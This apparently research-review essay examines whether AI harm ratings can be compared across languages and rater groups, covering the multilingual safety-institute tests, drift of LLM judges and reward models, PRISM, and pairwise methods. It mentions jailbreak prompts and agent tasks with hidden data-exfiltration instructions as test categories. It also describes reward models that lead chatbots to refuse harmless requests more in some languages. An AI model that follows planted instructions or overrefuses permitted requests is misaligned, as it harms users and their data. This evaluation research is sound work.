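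This could also shape how a model behaves, because developers often train models using a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings. Mishra and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on the crowd's collective judgement may not capture every group's preferences. They recommend examining the items that a group rates differently from the reference, and keeping those ratings in the training data if they reflect a distinctive view.

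Another of their recommendations fits less well with this aim. They suggest that developers who work from guidelines choose, from each group, the raters whose scores follow severity most closely. With expert labels as the reference, this would keep every group in the panel but favour the members who agree with the experts.

The objection to a single scale is convincing when the goal is to learn what different people find harmful. But claiming that a chatbot is more harmful in country B than in country A requires a common scale. If country A's 2.0 and country B's 2.8 are on unrelated scales, the 0.8 gap has no meaning. The two measures can't replace a common scale, because they ignore uniform shifts in scores. Even comparing groups on these measures requires a reference that applies to every group.

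Without a common scale, a developer can still compare two versions of a chatbot within each country. If the same raters in country A score both versions and rate the new one less harmful, and raters in country B do too, the new version is less harmful by both publics' standards, even if a 2 means different things in the two countries. But the developer can't use these comparisons to determine which country's users face more harm, and therefore where safety work is most urgent.

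A common scale also doesn't require a single harm level for each item. An analyst could give the image from the n-word prompt separate levels for Black raters and for everyone else, and link the groups through images they appear to judge alike. The analyst would then report the disagreement as part of the result instead of counting it as error. But the link would still depend on anchor equivalence for the remaining images.

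## Safety tests in ten languages: different annotators for each language

All the rater groups in DIVE judged nearly the same images, but safety tests that compare languages usually need different raters for each language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the EU ran in early 2025. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

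The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (trying to talk a model out of its safety rules). Annotators marked each answer as acceptable if it didn't enable or encourage harm. The published results list the models as A and B without revealing which is which.

On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. In every language, the acceptance rate was above 80% for Model A and above 60% for Model B, and within about 10–15% of the English result. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards in other languages lag slightly behind those in English.

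The lag varied by language and category. French annotators accepted more than 90% of both models' answers outside the jailbreaking set, and overall French was about one percentage point from English. On 400 Japanese prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, annotators accepted 80% of one model's answers and 93% of the other's. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, especially outside English. On privacy, English did worse than the other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B.

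### What else changed with the language

Singapore's institute annotated English and Malay, Canada's annotated Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Australia's annotated Mandarin. France, Japan, Kenya and Korea annotated French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Korean respectively. Each language had different annotators (a nested design), so a low score for Kiswahili could come from the answers or from how the Kenyan annotators rated them.

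The prompts also differed slightly between languages. The Cantonese and Farsi sets contained no jailbreaking prompts, so an average for either language leaves out the area where models did worst. Translation changed some requests. For example, the Malay version of an English request to "forge" handwriting used a word for "copy", which sounds more innocent.

The models often answered in the wrong language. More than 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English. Many other Telugu answers had nothing to do with the question, and the annotator marked them harmless for that reason. A model can therefore look safe in a language because it doesn't understand what the user wants.

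Annotators also seem to have applied the shared guidelines differently. Canada's Cantonese annotator accepted an answer that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure, because it carried a warning and the guidelines seemed to allow such answers, though the annotator thought this rule questionable. But in an example about DNA-testing another person's hair, a human annotator rejected an answer for its tone and level of detail despite its warnings. Both verdicts could be right, since the answers differ, but they suggest different views of when a warning makes an answer acceptable.

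In Korea, four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their own verdicts on a second look. Farsi and Telugu had only one annotator each.

### Whether 80% of the mismatches were real

Vij and colleagues address the concern that the annotators caused the differences between languages. They looked at mismatches, where an answer was rated acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse. They attribute over 80% of these to differences in the content of the answers and the rest to annotators who judged similar answers differently.

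Each language's analysis came from the institute that had annotated it, so the people sorting the mismatches seem to have supplied one of the two ratings being compared. They could, however, read both answers. If a model refuses a request in English and fulfils it in Mandarin, its behaviour explains the mismatch without any difference in rater strictness. Australia's annotators report many such cases, and the claim is convincing for them.

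It is harder to tell whether a disagreement comes from the annotators or the answers when both answers are partly helpful. One French example involves a story about a rogue agent who disables copyright enforcement. The English annotator found the English answer too vague to act on, while the French annotator found the French answer detailed enough. France's institute attributed the disagreement to the annotators because the answers were similar. But the two answers list partly different methods, so someone else could have attributed it to content.

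In 21 of 496 Farsi cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. Most of these Farsi answers were broadly safe but contained an unsafe detail. When asked about a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms, the model advised contacting the authorities in its English answer, and in its Farsi answer it advised talking to the neighbour. The content clearly differs, but the Farsi annotator also had to decide that the detail was bad enough to reject the answer. A more lenient annotator might have accepted it, and the two ratings would then have matched.

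A lenient annotator can also hide a real difference. When a user proposed denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea and the Farsi answer only gently disagreed. The annotators rated both answers acceptable, so the pair was not counted as a difference.

Even if the sorting were perfect, the share of mismatches caused by content wouldn't measure how much of the gap content caused. Differences in content can raise or lower the acceptability rate and cancel out, while a difference in strictness pushes every case in the same direction. Suppose a language has 1,000 answers and 100 mismatches with English. In 40 of them the content is worse than in English, in 40 it is better, and in 20 a stricter annotator rejected an answer that was just as good. The acceptability rate is then two percentage points lower than in English. The annotator caused the entire gap, although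 80% of the mismatches come from differences in content.

The Cantonese results resemble the first part of this example. Most mismatches came from content, but they were about equally common in both directions, so they produced little difference in the average.

On the jailbreaking prompts, Korea's institute found 127 mismatches between Korean and English that were due to content. The safeguards failed only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. In another 19 cases the evaluators' judgements differed, and all of these counted against Korean. If the two lists don't overlap, differences between evaluators account for 13% of the mismatches (19 of 146) but 22% of the net difference (19 of 88), because the content mismatches partly cancel out. Most of the Korean gap therefore still looks real, though content explains less of it than the count of mismatches suggests.

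### One answer under different laws

Canada's Cantonese annotator ran into a problem that correcting for strictness wouldn't solve. The institute wrote the prompts for Hong Kong, in the local dialect and traditional characters, and adapted names and copyright terms to match. But the annotator judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and by those standards some of the requests were no longer harmful.

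One of them concerned the text of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965 and his Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016, so a chatbot that prints the whole poem doesn't infringe copyright in Canada. The UK and France protect works for 70 years after the author's death, so the same answer reproduces a copyrighted poem there until the end of 2035.

Hong Kong's copyright term is 50 years, as Canada's used to be, so for Eliot it didn't matter which of the two the annotator had in mind. It would matter for J.R.R. Tolkien, who died in 1973. His copyright has expired in Hong Kong, but Canada switched to 70 years at the end of 2022 and protects his books until the end of 2043.

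The Eliot answer would fail anchor equivalence because a French annotator would have good reason to reject it and a Canadian annotator would have good reason to accept it.

The example also shows that an answer's harm can vary within a language. Cantonese speakers live in Hong Kong, mainland China, Malaysia and Canada, and French is an official language in 27 countries. A developer who wants to know how harmful an answer is "in French" has to choose which country's laws and readers to consider.

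### One LLM judge for every language

A language model can read all ten languages, so it could potentially serve as a bridge rater. Vij and colleagues used a third model as an LLM judge (a language model that assesses other models' answers) in every language. The institutes then compared its verdicts with those of their annotators.

| Language | Annotators' institute | Verdicts where judge and annotators differed |
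|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% |
| French | France | 8.3% |
| Korean | Korea | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | Canada, Singapore, Kenya, Singapore | 5% or less |

(France's institute reports only 3% disagreement about whether answers were acceptable and 8% about whether they were refusals, so the percentages in the table may include both.)

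It is tempting to read the table as a list of languages in which the judge is unreliable. But a discrepancy can't show who moved. In the additive model,

human gap = harm gap + difference in human strictness

judge gap = harm gap + difference in judge strictness

Subtracting the judge's gap from the human raters' gap removes the harm gap and leaves only the difference between the two strictness terms. Suppose human raters score the chatbot 0.8 higher for harm in country B than in country A, and an LLM judge scores it 0.5 higher. If the judge is equally strict in both languages, the harm gap is 0.5 and country B's raters are 0.3 stricter than country A's. If the two groups of raters are equally strict, the harm gap is 0.8 and the judge is 0.3 more lenient in country B's language. The harm gap could also be 0.3, with country B's raters 0.5 stricter and the judge 0.2 stricter in country B's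 language. Like V-Dem's bridge coders, the judge helps only if it applies the same standard everywhere.

The finding that other languages lag behind English depends partly on Vij and colleagues' decision to use the human verdict wherever it disagreed with the automated one. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the first account of the test, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reported that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, apart from some categories such as privacy. Human reviewers then found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Using the human verdict is sensible if the automated judge missed harm that native speakers noticed, but it would exaggerate the lag if the annotators outside Singapore were stricter.

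Some disagreements were plainly the judge's mistakes. One Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), and the judge still recorded no refusal. In Farsi, it missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. But the most common disagreement was about answers that gave a warning and then provided the harmful information. The judge often accepted these and people often didn't, which may reflect a different threshold as much as a mistake.

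Japan's institute published enough detail to show the direction of the disagreement on its 400 prompts.

| | Accepted by annotators | Accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 79.8% | 89.8% |
| Model 2 | 92.5% | 97.3% |

The judge was more lenient than the annotators with both models, though it agreed that Model 2 was safer. The annotators also rejected all 52 answers that the judge rejected, but some annotators may have gone along with the judge's verdict, which they could see while they worked. They could also see the model's name. Japan's institute recommends hiding both in future.

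### The later test of agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that kept the LLM judges' verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet. Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were malicious, and others contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send out private data. Annotators and two LLM judges decided whether each agent had behaved safely.

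The disagreement was larger this time. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the average at about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. The highest figures for a single language were 36% and 41%. Hiding the verdicts may have contributed, but the tasks, agents and judges had also changed, and an agent's long series of actions is harder to assess than a chatbot's answer.

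Both judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages and stricter in Mandarin. It isn't clear whether the judges were unusually strict in Mandarin or the Australian annotators unusually lenient. The judges' agreement doesn't show which, because two language models can share a bias.

The annotators also handled hard-to-assess cases differently. Some chose pass or fail anyway, while others readily marked them "not applicable". Seah and colleagues calculate the pass rate by dividing the passes by all the tasks, including those marked not applicable. If one annotator passes ten doubtful cases out of 156 and another marks the same ten as not applicable, the second annotator's pass rate will be 6.4 percentage points lower. English had an average pass rate of about 40%, only marginally above the other languages, so such differences between annotators could easily change how the languages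 rank.

In the follow-up, staff from Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's annotations of the English tasks, which was a first step toward linking the institutes' ratings. If the checkers had first scored those tasks independently, the institutes could have compared their strictness on shared items.

### How far LLM judges drift between languages

Researchers can test a judge more directly by giving it the same answers in several languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) did this with professionally translated material in 23 languages. They tested four LLM judges, which scored answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models. The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest.

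The judges and reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web pages was −0.81. Higher scores mean better answers, so in safety tests this bias would make a chatbot look less harmful in Hindi than in French even if its answers were the same. Two additional judges showed the same tendency. For one of them, safety scores differed by up to 1.28 points between languages, more than the 0.8-point gap in the chatbot example.

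Developers typically test whether a judge prefers the better of two answers in the same language. This test doesn't reveal a bias that applies to a whole language, because a judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer will still rank Hindi answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe a reward model that picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With one cutoff for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

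Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores when they are less sure what good text in a language looks like. Scores did rise with the models' uncertainty, but they still differed between languages after the researchers controlled for it.

These results make the judge's leniency a plausible reason for the discrepancy in Telugu, which has little text online. They don't explain the larger discrepancy in Japanese. Of the 23 languages in Zhou and colleagues' tests, Japanese was among those that one judge scored most strictly on safety. This is weak evidence because the institutes used a different judge, but it suggests that the Japanese annotators or the particular answers may have mattered more than the judge's leniency.

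The type of harm matters too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The table shows how consistently each judge decided whether an answer was safe across the languages, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is what chance would produce.

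| Judge | Regulated advice and automated decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Command A | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | not defined | 0.50 |

GPT-4o mini has no figure in the first column because it gave every answer the same verdict. Its verdicts matched 100% of the time, but they can't show differences in harm. Command A's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time on the same material, yet its figure is close to zero because its verdicts hardly ever varied. Raw agreement can make a judge look much more dependable than it is.

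Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean that a judge favours some languages. The judges also changed their verdicts when Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded an English answer, so part of the inconsistency is noise rather than a lasting shift like the one Zhou and colleagues found.

Judges also apply different standards, so a developer's choice of judge affects which answers count as unsafe. On regulated advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all, while most of the other judges were far more permissive.

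Earlier work found even less consistency. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu of five judges in 25 languages, where agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on a similar scale. Agreement was lower for languages with little training data, even when developers had trained the judge for multilingual use.

Having a judge assess translations of an answer in several languages and take a vote may not reliably cancel the drift. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that simple voting was unstable and did worse than a single verdict on some tasks, while a method that learns from the disagreements made judges more consistent. But a judge could become perfectly consistent by applying an American standard in every language. That would make it a better bridge rater, but it would not make it a good judge of what harms people in Kenya.

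### Bangla insults

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compared how five language models and five native speakers rated the offensiveness of 100 Bangla insults and slang expressions on a scale from 1 to 5. The native speakers agreed closely with one another. The models rated the expressions as more offensive, averaging 3.88 against the native speakers' 2.99, a difference of 0.90 before rounding.

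This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found judges more generous in languages with less text online, because the tasks are very different. Habib and colleagues also didn't compare the models' ratings with native speakers' ratings of English slang. If the models are just as harsh about English slang, the 0.90 isn't drift between languages and would cancel out in a comparison with English.

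Individual expressions give better evidence that the models were wrong. The native speakers rated an expression meaning "go trip and fall" 1.0, while the models rated it 4.5. The models also underrated some serious threats, including one they rated 3.0 and the native speakers rated 5.0. Habib and colleagues argue that the models react to crude words and miss the meaning of the whole phrase.

Subtracting 0.90 from every model rating would therefore correct the average but make the worst errors worse. The threat would fall from 3.0 to 2.1, while "go trip and fall" would still get 3.6.

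## The PRISM conversations: each person rates different answers

The raters in PRISM, a dataset of ratings for training chatbots, had almost no material in common, whereas annotators in different countries in the multilingual safety tests judged answers to the same translated prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two about the person's values and two about something controversial in their community. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and 99% of the text is in English.

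Up to four models, picked at random, replied to each opening message. The person rated every reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

The scores measure how good people found a reply, not how harmful it was, so a strict rater gives lower scores here. People wrote their own prompts, so hardly anyone else rated the same replies, and a country's low average has the familiar two possible causes. (The same doubt applies to the effect that Saakyan and colleagues found for cultural zone in PRISM.)

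The average person rated about 14 of the 21 models, selected at random. PRISM is therefore much better suited to comparing models than to comparing countries.

### How people used the slider

The scores cluster at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, its starting point. The distribution is fairly smooth between these values, and most people used a wide part of the range for their opening ratings.

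PRISM also contains a few anchor items by accident. In 40 cases, two or more people sent the same message and got exactly the same reply. The highest and lowest scores for such a reply were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people typed "hello", received the same standard offer of help, and gave it scores from 21 to 100. Few people have strong values about a greeting, so much of that spread probably comes from how they use the slider.

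When one person received the same reply twice, the two scores differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. The identical replies nearly always appeared together, so people could see that they matched. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that individuals score consistently, since the same person might have scored the reply quite differently a week later.

These accidental anchors can't link countries. There are too few of them, 26 of the 40 had only two raters, and many are greetings.

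Kirk and colleagues consider a person who gives every answer a low score. This person may just use the slider differently, in which case an analyst should standardise the scores. But the person may also belong to a community that all the models serve badly, and then standardising would remove the evidence of that. Kirk and colleagues conclude that their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. They found only very minor differences between demographic groups' scores, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a group that gets worse replies and rates them more leniently would have an ordinary average.

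The 21 models ranked in the same order on raw and standardised scores, probably because random assignment gave every model a similar mix of strict and lenient raters.

### Topics and rankings that change with the sample

Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. People in the United States asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel. But no topic was exclusive to one group, and only 11% of the estimated links between personal characteristics and topics were statistically significant.

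Even modest differences in topic can affect a country's average score. Replies that refused to engage got significantly lower scores, as did replies that began by saying the model had no personal opinion. If Americans ask more about abortion and models often avoid the subject, Americans will give lower scores on average even if they are no stricter than other raters.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by comparing the scores each participant gave to different models' replies to the same opening message. The higher score won, and a difference of less than about five points counted as a tie. The rankings depended on who was in the sample. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. The rankings also depended on subject matter. Zephyr 7B did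 well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

Some of these changes in rank are probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the order of the top ten models changed a great deal. A regional ranking also reflects both the tastes of the people there and the subjects they chose, so it doesn't prove that Africans would still prefer Mistral 7B if they were rating answers to questions from people in other regions.

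In a simulation of how the choice of sample affects users, small panels picked the model that everyone else would have to use. Panels of American men tended to choose models that suited other Americans less well than those chosen by representative panels. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of the US sample, so any single model would disappoint most people to some extent.

### What comparisons within one rater remove

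Suppose one person gives two replies 80 and 60, and another gives the same replies 45 and 25. The second person is 35 points stricter, but both put the first reply 20 points ahead. In the additive model for harm scores, the subtraction is

[h(i) + s(r)] − [h(j) + s(r)] = h(i) − h(j)

The strictness s(r) cancels, whatever it is, and only the difference in harm h is left.

The Bradley-Terry model applies this to choices. It gives each output a score and uses the scores to predict which of two outputs a rater will pick. If raters pick the more harmful one, the probability of picking i over j is

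P(i over j) = exp(h(i) + s(r)) / [exp(h(i) + s(r)) + exp(h(j) + s(r))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(h(i) + s(r)) leaves

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[h(i) − h(j)]))

If i is one unit more harmful than j, the probability is 0.73 for both strict and lenient raters. Choices are also less sensitive to how widely a rater spreads scores, since doubling the spread leaves the same output on top.

A rater's strictness cancels out of a comparison only if it applies equally to both outputs. If a rater is one unit stricter about insults than about drug adverts, every comparison that rater makes between an insult and a drug advert is off by one unit.

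The larger limitation appears when every comparison lies within one language. Add any constant c(A) to the harm levels of all outputs in language A, and another constant c(B) to those in language B. For two outputs in language B,

[h(i) + c(B)] − [h(j) + c(B)] = h(i) − h(j)

Every predicted choice stays the same, so the choices contain no information about c(A) or c(B). Comparing scores confuses harm with strictness. Using choices within each language instead removes the strictness, but it also removes the harm gap.

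*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected about 90,000 human judgements of 30 models' answers in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language instead of translating a common set. Roughly 65,000 of the judgements were choices between two models' answers to the same prompt, and these were used to rank the models separately in each language. These rankings can show that GPT-4o beats Llama 2 in both Hindi and Odia, but not whether GPT-4o's answers are better in Hindi than in Odia.

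Many of the models were evaluated in several languages, but one could serve as an anchor only if it were equally good in each language. That is unlikely for a model with more training text in Hindi than in Odia. Watts and colleagues also had people score individual answers from 0 to 5. These scores have an absolute level, but it depends on how strict each language's annotators were.

A bilingual rater could compare an output in language A directly with one in language B. Enough of these comparisons would determine the distance between the two languages, if the rater applied the same standard to both. Such a rater is a bridge rater, with the same weakness as V-Dem's bridge coders.

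### When scores carry more than rankings

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that discarding scores and keeping only each rater's ranking can waste information, even when raters distort the scale in different and unknown ways. They assume only that a rater gives a higher score to an item with a higher true value. The distortion can otherwise take any form, including one an opponent chooses to cause as much trouble as possible.

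In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two raters each score a different one of two items. Neither rater has compared the items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which is better. Always picking the item with the higher score does no better in the worst case, because one rater may give higher scores to everything. Wang and Shah showed that no fixed rule can beat guessing under every possible distortion of the scores.

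A rule with some randomness can. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

[1 + w(gap)] / 2

where w grows with the gap between the two scores, for example w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap). The bigger the gap, the more often the rule trusts it.

Suppose output P has a harm level of 0.8 and output Q has a harm level of 0.3. Rater 1 reports harm levels accurately, and rater 2 adds 1 to every harm level. Each rater gets one output, assigned by coin toss.

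| Assignment | Score for P | Score for Q | Gap | Chance of correctly picking P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 gets P, rater 2 gets Q | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Rater 1 gets Q, rater 2 gets P | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.80 |

On average, the rule has a 0.57 chance of being right, which is better than guessing. It works because the gap is wider when the stricter rater has the more harmful output than when the more lenient rater does.

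Wang and Shah extend the result to many raters who each score one of two items. If an opponent chooses how the scores are distorted, neither the mean nor the median is guaranteed to beat guessing, however many raters take part. A method that is guaranteed to beat guessing is to pair the raters, apply the random rule to each pair and take a majority vote. A similar method can rank a longer list when each rater scores two of the items. If all orders are equally likely at the start, this method is more likely to recover the whole order than any method that uses rankings alone.

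This protection greatly reduces accuracy when the raters are reliable. In a simulation with two perfectly accurate raters, the random rule was right just over 60% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right. With one biased rater, the random rule was right about 55% of the time and picking the higher score was right 50% of the time. Few developers would accept such a loss of accuracy when raters are only moderately inconsistent. The result matters more as a proof that scores can still be informative when raters share no items.

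The theorem depends on the coin toss, however. If rater 2 always gets output Q, only the first row of the table can occur, and the rule is right a third of the time. The assignment is also fixed when raters receive outputs by language. The theorem may therefore help in comparing PRISM's models, which were randomly assigned to people, but it cannot help in comparing languages that have separate raters.

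### How rater strictness could reach a trained model

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on harm scores pooled from both countries. Training adjusts the predictions f(i) to make the total squared error small:

sum of [x(r, i) − f(i)]², over all ratings

Here x(r, i) is rater r's score for output i. The reward model sees the text but not the rater. The text does reveal the language, though, and the language reveals which group of raters the score came from. The best prediction for an output in language L is therefore

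f(i) = h(i) + average strictness of the raters for L

The reward model has learned the language itself as a sign of harm.

Suppose raters in country B are 0.6 stricter than those in country A, and the developer's filter blocks any answer with a predicted harm above 2.4. An answer with a harm level of 2.1 has a predicted harm of 2.1 in country A and 2.7 in country B, so the filter blocks it only in country B. If the harm levels of possible answers are normally distributed with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1 in both countries, the filter blocks 16% of answers in country A and 34% in country B.

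The effect is less obvious when the developer uses the predictions to train the chatbot. Some training methods compare several replies to the same prompt, so a constant added to every reply's score cancels out. But the constant may not apply to refusals, because strict and lenient raters alike are likely to give a polite refusal a 0, the lowest score on the scale. Suppose the reward is usefulness minus predicted harm, a refusal gets a reward of 0, and the answer above has a usefulness of 2.4. Answering then gets 0.3 in country A and −0.3 in country B, so training favours answering in country A's language and refusing in country B's.

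The extra refusals are a fault if the 0.6 is only a difference in reporting, but they may be what people in country B want if it is a difference in judgement. A country with lenient raters could instead get a chatbot that refuses too little.

### What recent studies establish

The claim that strict raters lead to more refusals is a prediction. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support parts of this prediction, but none of those described here changed the raters' strictness and then measured refusals.

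The best evidence that reward models score some languages higher than others comes from Zhou and colleagues, who studied identical answers in 23 languages. With one cutoff for all languages, the share of answers that passed a reward model differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In one example, the question was why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of two answers accepted that premise. A reward model scored this answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the cutoff in Ukrainian but not in English.

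These shifts probably have little to do with national rater panels. Zhou and colleagues link them to the models' uncertainty in languages with less text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also finds that rewards are inconsistent across prompt languages, and suggests that the mix of languages in the pretraining data is the reason. Strict raters would add another shift, which could strengthen or offset these.

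*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) gives a parallel for the training step. It examines an automatic checker for mathematics that rewards a model only when its final answer matches the expected text exactly. For one model, the checker rejected 64% of the correct answers in Japanese, 12% in English and 7% in Chinese. Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers had the right number inside angle brackets. Wrong answers get no reward in any language, so the lost reward doesn't cancel, just as the extra 0.6 doesn't cancel when refusals score 0. In a training run, the model's accuracy rose from 65% to 74%, but the difference in reward errors between languages stayed large. Formatting is much easier to fix than human strictness, however. The pattern also varied by model, and for two others the worst-affected language was English.

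The prediction would be fairly easy to test. A developer could take one set of harm ratings, add 0.6 to all the scores in one language, train a chatbot on each version and compare how often the two chatbots refuse harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) provides suitable prompts in up to 60 languages, with harmful and harmless versions built from the same template. Its human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some refusals of those prompts may be justified. A language model also judged which responses were refusals, and its standard could differ between languages. Comparing the two chatbots within each language would remove any difference that affected both equally.

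### Three ways to keep strictness out of the reward model

In the chatbot example, country B's scores were 0.8 higher on the separate outputs and 0.6 higher on the shared ones. The table shows the harm gap a reward model would learn from such data if the shared outputs are equally harmful in both countries.

| Training data and method | Learned harm gap |
|---|---|
| Pooled scores | 0.8 |
| Scores with an offset for each language, no shared outputs | Any value fits equally well |
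| Pairs within one language | Any value fits equally well |
| Scores with offsets, plus shared outputs | 0.2 |

An offset is a number that the training procedure estimates for each rater or language and leaves out when the chatbot is in use:

sum of [x(r, i) − f(i) − b(r)]²

The offset b(r) is meant to capture the rater's strictness. Within one language, this works well if raters judge overlapping or randomly assigned outputs. Between languages, f(i) can rise by any constant for one language while b(r) falls by the same amount for its raters, so the developer's settings determine how the gap is divided between them. A strong penalty on large offsets puts the gap into f as harm, while a strong penalty on f with none on the offsets puts it into b as strictness. If the offsets absorb the whole gap, any real difference in harm disappears, just as it does when each rater's scores are standardised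 in a nested design.

Separate cutoffs for each language also have a practical weakness, since the system must recognise the language. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English sentences and set the cutoffs to accept half of the pure English material and half of the pure Hindi. A language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose to 75%.

Comparing two outputs rated by the same person removes the need to estimate that person's offset. The reward model trains on which output the person preferred, so any constant strictness cancels out. But the training data doesn't fix the reward model's overall score level for each language, which depends on pretraining and other details. This may help explain Zhou and colleagues' results, since developers had trained some of those reward models on pairs with the Bradley-Terry method.

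Pairs that include a refusal are especially useful because preferring the refusal to an answer reflects a judgement about that answer, not a habit of using high numbers. If people in country B choose refusals more often for the same translated requests, the developer has better evidence that they want a more cautious chatbot.

That evidence requires prompts shared across countries, and the Community Alignment dataset comes closer to providing them than PRISM does. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 choices from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with two-thirds of the choices in languages other than English. People chose the best of four answers to their own prompts and to prompts from the researchers. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. These prompts link countries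 only when the people judging the answers come from more than one country.

The dataset is also large enough to study countries separately. However, *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country preference dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and having too few ratings to train a model for a particular country.

In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues did use a fully shared set of prompts and answers. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, had professionals translate the prompts and answers, and showed 20 of the prompts to each of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Most of the answers differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, or in whether they put security above self-expression. Preferences differed widely within every country.

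Even when people respond to the same prompts, their choices don't show how harmful they find the answers. Someone who picks the best of four answers may think all four are fine or all four are harmful. Each person in the survey also chose among answers in only one language, so the choices alone can't place answers in different languages on a common scale. To do that, the developer would have to assume anchor equivalence for the translated answers. Measuring strictness as well would require raters to give the shared answers harm scores.

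The choice of answers also matters, because people can only express a preference between answers that differ. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%. They then trained models on PRISM's prompts, using a language model to pick the preferred answers. The training succeeded in shifting the models towards the chosen values when the answers were more varied, but barely shifted them when the answers were generated independently. Harm data could have the same problem. If all four answers to a dangerous question are cautious, raters in both countries may choose the clearest one, and the developer will learn nothing about how much danger either group would accept.

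## Designing a multilingual harm study with shared items and raters

A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot is more harmful in one language than in another could start with an existing benchmark. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and scored each on nine dimensions, including whether native speakers wrote the data and whether results appear separately for each language. None of the nine covers whether the languages share raters or rated items, so a benchmark could get full marks even if its results could not be compared across languages.

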